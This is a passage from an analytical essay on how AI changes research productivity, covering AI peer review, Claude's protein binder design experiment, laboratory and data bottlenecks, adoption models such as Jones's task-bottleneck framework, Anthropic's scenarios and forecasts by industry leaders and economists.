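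The cap may also do little to slow the growth in submissions, because it limits each submitter but not the number of submitters. Ten co-authors can submit 20 papers a month between them. If AI lets many more people write papers, archives and journals will need ways to check each paper with less work.

### AI reviewers and recorded histories

AI may reduce the work of checking as well as add to it. In the ten-hour example, an AI reviewer that cut human checking from four hours to one would raise the gain from twofold to fivefold, provided the reviewer took little time to run. Xu reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study already used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review.

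Claude Science includes a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations (Campus Technology, *Anthropic, NVIDIA Move AI Agents Deeper into Scientific Workflows*). The app also records the code and messages behind each figure, so a colleague who doubts a result can go straight to a particular step, such as where the app excluded certain patients, without reconstructing the whole analysis.

Early users found these features helpful but still had to check the output. Mackenzie interviewed three of them for *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*. The neuroscientist Stephen Francis said accuracy improved noticeably after Anthropic added a button that makes the app review its own work sceptically. Jerome Lecoq, who used the app for literature reviews, valued the record of where each fact came from, but his team still found occasional mistakes and had to check the reviews carefully. None of the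 three measured how much time the features saved.

An AI reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the AI whose work it checks. Suppose 10% of analyses contain an error and a reviewer catches 80% of errors, which leaves errors in 2%. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding both models share, the reviewer misses those and catches 80% of the rest, which leaves errors in 6%. A test with known answers or a reviewer from another company may help more than a second pass by the same model.

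The measured results so far are mixed. At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewers took over much of the checking, and the share of changes that were later reversed did not rise. In the *Level Up!* survey of 2,590 developers, respondents said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of code. Perhaps the busiest teams adopted it first, or the time it saved went into reviewing more code.

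AI has had more trouble judging scientific ideas. Bao and colleagues asked three AI models to rate the same hypotheses as the scientists, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 (1 would be perfect agreement). The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. They then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. Given two ideas in biology, it picked the one a scientist had rated as more novel 69% of the time, and the one rated as more likely to be true 67% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a separate set of conference submissions, human peer reviewers agreed with one another 61% of the time.

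Once trained, such a model can screen thousands of ideas cheaply, so the 1,700 hours of expert time are needed only once. But the model was trained on scientists' ratings of ideas, not on whether the ideas turned out to be true. If biologists underrate hypotheses that look unlike their own work, the model will probably underrate them too.

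## Experiments and data that software does not supply

Claude can design a new protein in a day, but making and testing it still takes weeks. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) gives the full account of Anthropic's experiment with binders, small proteins meant to stick to a chosen target, in enough detail to follow a single binder from request to result.

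### One protein, step by step

One of the targets was RBX1, a small human protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. Anthropic gave Claude the target's name and a few basic facts, along with 16,000 words of general instructions for running a design project. Claude worked on RBX1 for 24 hours without scientific help. It chose which part of the protein's surface to target, ran public specialised models to generate shapes, and used others to find amino-acid sequences that should fold into those shapes. It then predicted how each design would bind to RBX1, improved the most promising ones, and delivered a ranked list of 30.

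The rest was physical work. Cells build proteins from instructions in DNA, so someone had to make a piece of DNA for each design. A Swiss company, Adaptyv Bio, produced, or expressed, the proteins in a test tube using the machinery of cells. It fixed them to a sensor and washed RBX1 over them at several concentrations. Twist Bioscience, in California, made the same designs in human cells and tested them separately.

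Twelve of the 30 designs bound. Adaptyv Bio found that Claude's first choice bound RBX1 with a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar. The dissociation constant is the concentration of target at which half the binding sites are full, so a lower number means tighter binding. The winning design from an open RBX1 binder competition had a dissociation constant of 45 nanomolar on the same plate.

Anthropic stopped there, but an ordinary project would use the results to design a second batch. The table gives rough figures for one target and 30 designs. The design budget is Anthropic's, but the laboratory times and the laboratory price of $100 per design are assumptions. Horsman's minimum estimate for the whole experiment implies about $70 per design.

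| Step | Time | Cost | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 day | Up to $10,000 | Replaces weeks of specialist work |
| DNA synthesis | 10 days | $1,500 | Nothing |
| Expression | 4 days | $500 | May reduce failures |
| Binding test | 7 days | $1,000 | Speeds up the analysis |
| Redesign | 1 day | Depends on computing | Replaces about a week of specialist work |

If a specialist needs four weeks for the first design, one round takes 49 days without Claude and 22 days with it, a 2.2-fold gain. Two rounds take 77 days without Claude and 44 with it, and the gain falls to 1.75-fold because the laboratory work has doubled. An AI that designed proteins instantly would save only one more day per round.

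The $10,000 budget works out at $4 per processor hour, more than the $2.50 assumed earlier. At that price, the computing could cost more than the $8,000 of specialist labour it replaces, though a laboratory might still pay for faster results.

AI can also speed up the analysis of measurements. In a separate test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 two kinds of raw data that a contract laboratory had collected on a chemical compound. Claude processed them in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement. But the laboratory had run a follow-up test on the third day, and Claude could analyse the results of that test only because a chemist had already run it.

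### Two hit rates

Across the 15 targets with usable results, 354 of Claude's 1,320 designs (27%) bound their target, and 14 targets had at least one binder. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%. A sixteenth target clumped during the tests, so neither laboratory could tell whether any of the 120 designs for it worked.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, without using specialised biology models for the design. In the binder experiment, GPT-6.2 worked out the three-dimensional shapes, while specialised models supplied the sequences and helped choose which designs to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs bound (10.9%), compared with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model.

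The hits were spread very unevenly across the targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 for IL-17A and only one for TrkA. Four of the five targets also appeared in Anthropic's experiment, where Claude's designs did well on at least two (54 of 90 bound VEGF-A and 49 of 90 bound IL-7Rα). Harder targets therefore probably don't explain OpenAI's lower rate. A likelier reason is that Claude used ten specialised programs to generate its shapes.

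Hit rates also depend on the starting point. When OpenAI's models rewrote the binding loops of six existing nanobodies (small antibodies), 70% of the 182 new versions bound.

### From binder to drug

A hit in these experiments means only that a protein stuck to its target. Anthropic did not test whether any of Claude's binders changed what the target does. TNFα, for example, causes inflammation by attaching to a receptor on cells. A protein that stuck to TNFα away from the part that attaches to the receptor might leave the inflammation unchanged.

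Drug developers also have to establish that a binder ignores other proteins, lasts long enough in the body and is safe. They usually test it in animals first, which is difficult if the binder doesn't recognise the animal's version of the target. Of 233 binders that Twist Bioscience tested against the mouse version, 130 bound it. For PD-L1, a target of cancer drugs, only 2 of 36 did. Shanehsazzadeh found that the number of differences between the human and mouse proteins at the predicted contact points did not indicate which binders would bind both, so the laboratory had to test them.

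Anthropic describes a tight binder as only the first step towards a drug, and notes that small proteins of this kind are not a standard type of medicine. A developer with ten binders instead of one is more likely to have one that passes the later tests, but also has more proteins to test.

### Ideas waiting for experiments

The backlog of untested hypotheses in Google's survey suggests a similar build-up outside protein design. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are moving from computational work to physical experiments and validation.

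The backlog of untested ideas can grow even while science speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas worth testing each month and tests eight, so its backlog grows by two. AI then doubles the number of ideas to 20 and saves enough desk time for the laboratory to test ten. The backlog now grows by ten a month, although the laboratory does 25% more experiments than before. The experiments may also be better, if the laboratory can pick the best ten ideas from the longer list.

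There is good evidence that generating ideas has become easier relative to testing them. But the survey relies on scientists' own impressions of their backlogs, and some of the waiting ideas may not be worth testing, so the evidence doesn't show how many valuable discoveries are waiting for laboratory time.

### AI at the bench

AI could also help with the experiments themselves. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who do hands-on research in laboratories or in the field. Five used AI every day, but the group mostly used it at their desks for programming, planning and writing.

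The most common objection was that an AI mistake could ruin an experiment that is hard to repeat. One neuroscientist's group spends six months acquiring and training rats and three months building implants by hand, and the surgery can take 8 to 16 hours. If repeating the experiment would take 1,500 hours of work, an unchecked AI answer that saves one hour is worth using only if its chance of ruining it is below 1 in 1,500. Nuclear fusion researchers had similar worries because they get few chances to use a shared laser and can't easily repeat a failed shot.

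Scientists also cannot use ordinary AI tools in some workplaces. A fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks from its clean room to prevent contamination. The neuroscientist keeps phones and laptops away from his experiments because Wi-Fi may interfere with the electrodes.

Tacit knowledge was the other obstacle. A researcher who tests robots in deserts and on volcanoes couldn't describe a robot's movements well enough for ChatGPT to help fix the robot. A biochemist said AI couldn't plan a whole experiment for her because it had no information about how the work moved between the rooms of her laboratory.

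Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. The biochemist could write down the layout of her laboratory, but the roboticist may need an AI that can watch the robot. Chatbots already help with simpler physical problems. A primate researcher asked ChatGPT by voice which blade to use on acrylic glass, and a psychologist used it to troubleshoot a graphics card that had nearly made her cancel a day of experiments.

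The interviewees wanted tools such as a monitor to warn them when someone leaves an incubator open, a mistake that had once set back a colleague's work by weeks. But such a monitor needs cameras or sensors in the room, which a laboratory would have to buy and install before it could use the software.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are. Many of the participants were students or early in their careers, and most had text-based chatbots in mind.

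### Incomplete and inconsistent data

A project that needs no new experiments can still stall for lack of good data. In a 2026 post on Anthropic's site, the researcher Laura Luebbert describes how her team tested AI agents on NCBI Virus, a public collection of virus sequences. Anyone can open the database, but much of the logic behind its search filters exists only in its web page. To run the same search in code, an agent has to combine several services with different rules.

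The team wrote 120 realistic requests covering 40 pathogens and worked out the correct number of records for each by hand. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3% across AI systems. One request, for Ebola sequences from people in Africa in the first half of 2014, should have returned 266 records. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, returned 106 on the first attempt, 15 on the second and 5 on the third.

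Luebbert's team then used the sequences to estimate when the outbreak began. The hand-collected set gave January 2014. One of the agent's sets gave 1922, which any virologist would reject. The set of 106 gave April 2014, which looks plausible, but that set was missing all the sequences from Guinea.

Better software solved most of this problem. The team built gget virus, a program that runs each search the same way every time. With it, every agent scored above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. Luebbert expects that future agents may not need such a program, but she argues that repeating a difficult search from scratch each time would still be slow and hard to audit.

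No search program can recover information that nobody recorded. If a laboratory deposits a virus sequence without the collection date, an agent can't use it to date an outbreak. Inconsistent records cause subtler errors. One hospital may use the "location" field for where patients live and another for where they were tested, and a map that combines the two will be wrong. An agent might detect the mismatch, but someone at the hospitals would have to explain it.

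Unpublished failures are even harder to replace. A model trained only on successful designs has no examples of designs that looked good and failed. Before Claude started work, Anthropic needed a way to rank its designs, so Shanehsazzadeh compared scoring methods on a public collection of 3,532 designs, of which 391 had bound and 3,141 had failed. The comparison required both groups because it measured how well each method ranked binders above failures. The best combination scored 0.66, where 1 would mean ranking every binder above every failure, compared with 0.55 for AlphaFold3 alone.

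Anthropic has also released its own results, including the 966 designs that did not bind. Most laboratories have less reason to publish failures, because preparing the data takes time and brings little credit. A drug company with decades of failed experiments on file may therefore get much more from a free model than a university group without such records.

### Fewer tests per success

The strongest case for faster progress is that better predictions reduce the need for experiments. Early binder projects screened between 10,000 and 100,000 designs, while recent ones have needed only tens or hundreds. This also makes the method easier to adopt, because a group that needs to test 30 designs can order them from a contract laboratory instead of building a system to screen thousands.

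If each design has the same independent chance h of binding, a laboratory needs an average of 1/h tests to find one that binds. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, it needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − h) tests. The 27% in the table is Claude's overall hit rate, and the 49% is the rate for the designs it ranked first.

| Hit rate | Average tests per binder | Tests for a 95% chance of a binder | Cost of those tests at $100 each |
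|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 | $29,900 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | $2,900 |
| 27% | 3.7 | 10 | $1,000 |
| 49% | 2.0 | 5 | $500 |

Raising the hit rate from 10% to 27% cuts the cost by about two-thirds but saves much less time. A laboratory can test 29 designs side by side almost as quickly as ten, so a round still takes about three weeks. The higher hit rate saves time by reducing the number of rounds needed, which shortens the average wait for a binder from 4.6 weeks to 3.1 with ten designs per round.

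Real designs for the same target also tend to succeed or fail together. Claude produced 41 ranked lists in its three main sets of runs, and 44% of the designs in the top five places bound. If every design had the same 44% chance, about 39 of the 41 lists would have had a binder in the top five. Only 27 did, because the hits were concentrated on easy targets. On TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, 72 of 90 designs bound, while none of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP did.

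This was hard to predict from Claude's scores. Designs for the three least successful targets typically scored 0.68 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly below the 0.72 for VEGF-A, where most designs bound. A laboratory would still have had to run the experiments to find out which projects had failed.

When each success takes fewer tests, scientists may also attempt more, so better prediction does not necessarily free up laboratories, even though it lets a field get more from each experiment. A laboratory that needs a third as many tests per binder but pursues three times as many targets runs as many tests as before. Structural biologists, for example, kept solving structures by experiment at about the same rate after AlphaFold2 arrived.

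### Robotic laboratories

Robots could run more of the experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a collaboration with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed experiments, an automated laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. Scientific American reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and reduced the cost by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark from a Stanford laboratory.

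All of those results came from one protein. According to The Decoder, a standard test detected only six of the 12 other proteins the team tried, and people still had to improve the protocols and handle the chemicals. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) cautions against crediting AI with the whole gain. Even so, 600 tests a day is far more than a few people could do by hand, and the approach should suit other problems that a machine can break down into thousands of small, similar tests.

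AI can sometimes improve a bench method without robots. OpenAI reports that, in work with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 made a common way of copying DNA in cells 79 times more efficient. Other laboratories can then adopt such an improvement from written instructions, much as they would adopt software. But the cells don't grow any faster, so the experiment may take as long as before.

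The robots are also equipment, so buying and installing them causes delays. A laboratory then has to connect them to its other instruments and adapt its procedures. Hou and colleagues describe the robotic arms now available for laboratory chores as expensive and inflexible, and say that most academic laboratories don't have them. One of their interviewees worked at a company that had considered automating the placement of fragile clumps of living cells under a microscope, but decided that a person could do it more reliably.

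Better predictions can make a robot harder to justify by reducing the number of tests a laboratory runs. A hypothetical robot that costs $400,000 to buy and install and saves $20 of labour per test pays for itself after 20,000 tests. That takes about a month at 600 tests a day, but about 56 years in a laboratory that tests 30 designs a month. If better predictions cut that laboratory's tests by two-thirds, the robot would take more than 160 years to pay for itself.

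Small laboratories will therefore mostly have to rent time on someone else's machines, as they do with sequencers, and may have to queue for it. If 1,000 groups used Claude's instructions to design 30 binders each, they would order 30,000 proteins, about 23 times as many as Anthropic's experiment produced results for. The groups could all download the instructions at once, but contract laboratories might need to install more machines and train more staff before they could test all the designs.

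## From the spread of tools to total research output

A queue at the contract laboratories would delay every group that ordered proteins, including the earliest adopters of the software that designed them. A field's gain from a tool therefore depends on more than how many scientists use it, but that number is a good place to start. If a share a of researchers adopt a tool and each then produces k times as much as before, average output per researcher, compared with a world without the tool, is:

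1 + a(k − 1)

The earlier example of AI experts and ordinary scientists is a special case of this formula. Anthropic has estimated k for current AI in many fields, including 1.41 for chemistry and 2.02 for statistics. If half of researchers adopt AI, average output rises to 1.21 in chemistry and 1.51 in statistics. If only a fifth do, which is roughly the share of surveyed social scientists who regularly use coding agents, the averages are 1.08 and 1.20.

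The speed of diffusion determines when this gain arrives. Suppose every statistician eventually adopts and adoption follows a logistic curve. As adoption rises from 10% to 90%, average output rises from 1.10 to 1.92. With a growth rate b of 1 per year, this takes 4.4 years and output grows by about 13% a year. With b at 0.5, it takes 8.8 years and output grows by about 6.5% a year. Growth from adoption then slows because almost nobody is left to adopt, so extending the trend would greatly overestimate later growth.

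An earlier start has a lasting benefit, though. If the whole adoption curve moves four years earlier, a field gains 4(k − 1) years' worth of its old output, however steep the curve is. That is about four years' worth in statistics and 1.6 in chemistry.

The average k may also change as use widens. Suppose the quarter of a field with the most to gain adopts first and doubles its output, the next quarter gains 40%, and the remaining half gains 10%. Early studies would find a k of 2, but once everyone had adopted, the average would be 1.4. Shared equipment can lower k further, because each new adopter who sends samples to the same microscope centre lengthens the queue for the others.

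Practice and better models raise k. In a study by He and colleagues, for example, software developers appeared to gain much more from AI after nine months of use than at first. Estimates of k may therefore be too low if they come from beginners and too high if they come from enthusiasts.

### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Jones's rule for handing a single task to a machine is part of a larger model that shows what determines k. In the model, research consists of many tasks that contribute to some outcome, such as survival with heart disease or the efficiency of a solar cell. A team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, its productivity at those tasks, and θ (theta), which measures how strongly weak tasks hold back the rest.

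An example with two tasks shows what θ means. Each task starts with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one task to 100. If θ is 1, progress follows the ordinary average and rises to 50.5. If θ is 0, it follows the geometric average and rises to 10. If θ is −1, it follows the harmonic average, which gives much more weight to low values, and rises only to 1.98. If θ is minus infinity, the strictest bottleneck, progress equals the output of the weaker task and stays at 1.

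The team can do better than this by moving money to the weaker tasks. If people did every task before AI arrived, Jones's equations reduce to:

gain = [(1 − g) + g × c^(−q)]^(−1/q), where q = θ/(θ − 1)

Here g is the share of tasks that AI takes over, and c is how much more work a dollar buys from AI than from a person. The value of q is one half at θ = −1 and 1 under the strictest bottlenecks.

Suppose a project has ten equal tasks and a budget of $10, with $1 for each task. AI then takes over six of them and does unlimited work at no cost, so the team can spend $2.50 on each of the other four. Under the strictest bottlenecks, progress depends entirely on those four tasks, so it rises 2.5-fold. At θ = −1, progress is the harmonic average of output across all ten tasks, and it rises 6.25-fold. Higher output on the four human tasks contributes a factor of 2.5, and unlimited output on the other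 six contributes another factor of 2.5.

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Strictest bottlenecks, c = 10 | Strictest bottlenecks, unlimited AI | θ = −1, c = 10 | θ = −1, unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.88 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 | 6.76 | 100 |

When AI can do only 30% of a laboratory's tasks, making it infinitely productive adds little. The laboratory would gain more from an AI that could do another 30% of the tasks at c = 10.

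In Jones's examples, a third of research spending already goes to machines. At θ = −1, making machines infinitely productive at everything they now do would speed up progress 2.25-fold. But many of those machines are telescopes and centrifuges, and if AI could do only half of the machine tasks, the gain would be 1.44-fold. Even that would matter a great deal over 150 years. If productivity growth rose by about the same proportion, from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would rise about 50-fold in that time, instead of about 15-fold.

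These results depend heavily on the value of θ, and the evidence for it is indirect. Jones cites his study with Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. That study compared teams of different people, not teams with different machines, so AI may not follow the same pattern. Jones also gives an example from economics. His computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster.

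The table also shows only initial gains. Later gains will be smaller if maintaining the same percentage growth takes more and more effort. Jones cites evidence that this has happened with both economic growth and computer chips.

### Four stages multiplied together

Agrawal and colleagues use a formula that makes large gains look easier. They divide research into generating a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. Scientific productivity is the product of productivity at the four stages:

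ω = α × β × γ × δ

The number of new ideas is then ω times the number of scientists times the stock of existing ideas. Doubling productivity at any one stage alone doubles output. In Jones's model, by contrast, doubling productivity at a quarter of the tasks raises progress by only 16% when θ = −1.

The right formula depends on what AI improves. If AI raises the share of candidate drugs that bind from 10% to 20%, the same number of tests yields twice as many successes, and multiplication is correct. If AI produces equally good candidates twice as fast but the laboratory is already testing as many as it can, output hardly changes, and Jones's model is closer. Many tools do some of both. For example, Claude designed proteins faster than a specialist would have, and a larger share of them bound than usual.

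Even for success rates, the doubling is an approximation. In the idea stage, a team searches combinations of existing ideas and finds a usable one with probability 1 − e^(−βA), where A is the stock of existing ideas. Doubling β raises a probability of 9.5% to 18%, which is nearly double, but raises a probability of 63% only to 86%. A field that usually finds workable ideas therefore has proportionally less to gain from an AI that suggests more of them.

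Agrawal and colleagues don't conclude that explosive growth is likely. They expect human judgment to remain necessary. They also multiply productivity across the stages of research, so if a flood of candidates halved productivity in testing, it would cancel a doubling in design. They would call a rise in long-run economic growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's estimates of k come from its study of scientific use, published in November 2026 with Jones as one of the lead authors. According to 凤凰网's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a survey of scientists used five levels of AI involvement, from none to full automation, which the team treated as replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the human hours. The team then assigned a level to each research task according to how well AI can do it. On this basis, current AI could take over 27%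 to 52% of the hours in a new piece of research, with a median of 38%.

The study assumes that an AI agent costs $30 an hour, a researcher costs $95 an hour, and an agent works for 0.2 hours to save a researcher one hour. AI therefore does $95 worth of work for $6, which makes c about 16. If AI replaces 52% of researchers' hours, the same work costs 48% as much as before plus a small charge for AI, so a fixed budget buys about 1.95 times as much research. If AI replaces 27%, the budget buys 1.34 times as much. These results are very close to the published range for present AI, which is 1.35 to 2.02.

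The other two scenarios assume that AI does 75% or all of the work that isn't physical.

| Field | Present AI, widely adopted | 75% of non-physical work | All non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | About 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | About 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Arts | 1.35 | | 15–16 |

Arts and chemistry gain little from present AI, for different reasons. Historians and art scholars do little physical work, but much of their work involves interpretation. An interpretation of a painting, for example, is hard to score, which makes the task a poor fit for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score. Anthropic found that its ratings of AI's ability at a task correlated strongly (0.78) with how well the task suits this kind of training. Chemists have many tasks that AI can do, but around 40% of research time in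 chemistry, biology and materials science is physical, compared with about 4% in most fields.

Jones's formula fits the final column reasonably well. If AI takes over all the tasks, the gain equals c, or about 16, whatever θ is. If it takes over 60% of them, the gain is 3.3 at θ = −1. The middle column is harder to explain, because the formula gives only 5.2 when AI takes over 75% of the tasks at θ = −1. Anthropic may have assumed more than 75% automation in the fields that gain most.

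The 16-fold limit depends on an assumed price for AI, so it could change quickly. If AI cost half as much, the limit in computer science would double to about 32, but the gain in a laboratory science would rise only from 3.3 to 3.9. Halving the physical share to 20% instead, perhaps with robots, would raise the laboratory gain to 6.2. A chemistry department would therefore gain more from automating its bench work than from cheaper AI, provided the robots don't cost too much.

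Anthropic describes these as scenarios rather than forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the scenarios hold the research budget constant and don't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of hypotheses. Those omissions probably make the laboratory figures too high, unless AI also chooses better experiments.

Another omission could make all the figures too low. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* reports one estimate from the study that researchers spend 63.4% of their time on teaching, reviewing and other work outside their own research. The study's breakdown of research time leaves these hours out. If AI shortened this other work by a tenth and scientists put the saved time into research, their research time would rise by about 17%.

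### Hours saved and work finished

Scientists report much smaller gains than these. In the Google survey, Codreanu and colleagues found an average saving of nearly seven hours a week. If work that used to fill a 50-hour week now takes 43 hours, and a scientist spends the other seven on more of the same work, she produces about 1.16 times as much (50/43). That is close to an upper limit, because scientists spend some of the saved time checking AI output and may spend some on other things.

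The difference between 1.16 and Anthropic's estimates comes more from how much work scientists give to AI than from how fast AI does it. Scientists in OpenAI's study estimated that they finished tasks nearly twice as fast with AI. At that speed, a scientist who saves seven hours in a 50-hour week has used AI for work that would have taken 14 hours, or 28% of the week. AI doesn't speed up the rest of her work. She could save more time by using it for more of her tasks, at least where it does them well.

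All of these figures depend on scientists' impressions of their own work, but programmers leave better records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. People still have to decide what a program should do, fit the new code to the old, and find out whether it works, and writing code faster doesn't by itself reduce that work.

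Bottlenecks of ordinary strength can explain a gap that large. If coding becomes 2.8 times as productive and makes up about 30% of the work of a release, Jones's formula gives a 1.3-fold gain at θ = −1. Under the strictest bottlenecks, coding would have to make up about 36% of the work to give the same gain. The 180% increase in coding productivity is the top of a range, so coding's real share could be higher. A biologist who analyses data three times as fast but spends most of her week at the bench should expect a similarly modest rise in finished projects.

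### Papers and discoveries

Finished work can also increase without becoming more useful. Releases of the software increased more than downloads did. Measuring scientific output poses the same problem, because papers are much easier to count than discoveries.

A laboratory might publish ten papers a year, one of which reports something important. With AI, it publishes 15. If the extra five come from ideas it used to reject as too minor, it publishes 50% more papers but makes no more important discoveries. A second laboratory uses the time AI saves to try two risky projects. It publishes only eight papers, but two are important. Any measure based on the number of papers would rank the first laboratory higher, even though the second made more important discoveries.

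The surveys show some signs of the first pattern. For example, Anthropic's survey of social scientists found more working papers but not more journal submissions, and Google's survey found a shift towards safer questions.

AI has also helped people make important discoveries. A single discovery barely affects the number of papers, so paper counts can understate AI's contribution as well as exaggerate it.

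The models of Jones and of Agrawal and colleagues describe real advances. Jones's outcome might be survival or crop yield, and Agrawal and colleagues count ideas successfully put into practice. Using a k based on papers or hours in either model assumes that the extra work is as valuable as the old.

That assumption may fail even if scientists keep their standards constant. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Bloom and others, who found that research productivity had been falling in a range of fields, so maintaining the same growth rate took more and more researchers. If the effort needed for each advance grew by a hypothetical 5% a year, doubling research output would offset only 14 years of that increase.

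### Forecasts and their assumptions about diffusion

In 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026. His forecast requires the AI to get experiments done, but it doesn't require most biologists to become skilled users, because he imagined millions of copies of a very capable system working at once.

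A tenfold speedup is well above the three- to fourfold gain that his company's economists calculated for biology with all non-physical work automated. At θ = −1 and the study's prices, physical work would have to fall from 40% of research time to about 9% for a tenfold speedup. Even if AI were free, that share would have to fall to about 32%.

Choosing better experiments could close part of the gap. If each hour at the bench yielded 2.7 times as much, matching a rise in hit rate from 10% to 27%, the gain in biology would increase from 3.3-fold to 6.4-fold. Amodei's forecast is possible, but it depends on AI making physical research much more productive, which even a very capable AI would not necessarily do. Clinical trials would probably be harder to speed up this way than protein design.

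Other chief executives have been similarly optimistic. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that designing a drug might take months or even weeks instead of ten years. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. Altman's prediction is about access, the stage at which software already spreads fastest, so it could come true even if most people don't use that capacity effectively. Agrawal and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts help such companies raise money, which is a reason to give the forecasts less weight but not to dismiss them.

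The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest forecasts, also in 2024. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.55% and GDP by at most 0.90% over ten years. He left out the possibility that AI would transform science, because he thought such large advances unlikely within ten years, so his low figures aren't evidence that AI will do little for science.

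The exclusion already looks wrong for mathematics. But it may not make his GDP forecast much less accurate, because a theorem proved in 2026 is unlikely to affect many factories by 2034. Drug research could be different, though companies would need to get any new drugs through trials by then.

Charles Jones, another growth economist, has explored both ends of the range. In 2024 he considered what would follow if AI raised economic growth to perhaps 10% a year. In 2026 he and Tonetti built a model in which tasks complement one another and people keep doing the ones that improve most slowly. In that model, output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. AI adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in the first two decades and almost 0.7 in the next two. In a related calculation, automating all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of GDP,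 raises output by only 50%, even if AI can do unlimited amounts of it.

These figures are for the whole economy, and research could speed up much more. The economy has bottlenecks beyond those within research, because people benefit from a discovery only after someone has turned it into a product and others have started using it. So a tenfold increase in chemistry papers wouldn't be evidence against Charles Jones and Tonetti's figures.

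In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large economic effects will take decades even if its abilities improve quickly, because people and institutions take time to change how they work. One of their precedents is electricity, which did little for factories until owners had redesigned them around it.

AlphaFold2 only partly fits this argument. A forecast of decades would have been far too long for crystallographers, who only had to replace one step in an established procedure, but AlphaFold2's effect on other protein research was still growing after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale is more plausible for reorganising a laboratory around AI than for adding a tool to it.

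Liao and colleagues surveyed academics in OpenAI's free programme and found that 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. This figure doesn't show how large an increase they expected, since someone who expects a 5% increase would give the same answer as someone who expects a tenfold one.

According to 凤凰网, 38% of the 528 scientists Anthropic surveyed thought AI already matched top researchers at data analysis, and 94% expected it to by 2030. About 40% expected AI to carry out whole projects independently by 2030, and 64% by 2035. Radar Digital reports that 16% thought it would never do so. The respondents mostly worked in the life and health sciences and already knew AI well, so they may not represent scientists in general.

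The difference between 94% and 40% for the same year suggests that many of them expect bottlenecks to last. Neither figure is a forecast of how many laboratories will be using such an AI in 2030. A scientist could believe that AI will be able to run a whole project by then and still expect her own department to take another ten years to rely on it.

### Research without individual adopters

Forecasts based on adoption may miss a great deal if AI agents do the research themselves. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and none of them uses AI, but a company runs agents that produce as much as 500 researchers would. The field's output rises by half while a is still zero. The formula needs another term:

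1 + a(k − 1) + n

where n is the agents' own output, measured in the same units as a researcher's old output and divided by the number of researchers.

At the prices Anthropic assumes, n could grow quickly. A million dollars buys about 10,500 hours of a researcher's time. The same amount spent on agents, at $6 for each hour of work they replace, buys about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 working years. Anyone with the money could add that much research to a field without persuading any scientists to change how they work.

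AI has already contributed to results in mathematics and theoretical physics whose timing did not depend on how the typical researcher worked. Levent Alpöge needed Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but no other number theorist had to adopt it. An AI company met von Hippel's challenge in theoretical physics far sooner than most physicists could have learned to use AI that well.

These subjects suit agents unusually well because they involve almost no physical work, computers can do much of the checking, and people have already written down many of the important problems. The famous results are also a small part of what mathematicians produce, so they don't show that agents have doubled the output of the whole field. Quite possibly, n is already large for hard, well-defined problems and close to zero for the rest.

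Agents remove the delay before scientists adopt the tool, but scientists still need time to understand and use what it finds. Mathematicians can cite the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem from the day after the proof's release, and many earlier results that assumed it are now unconditional. Learning new methods from the proof will take much longer.

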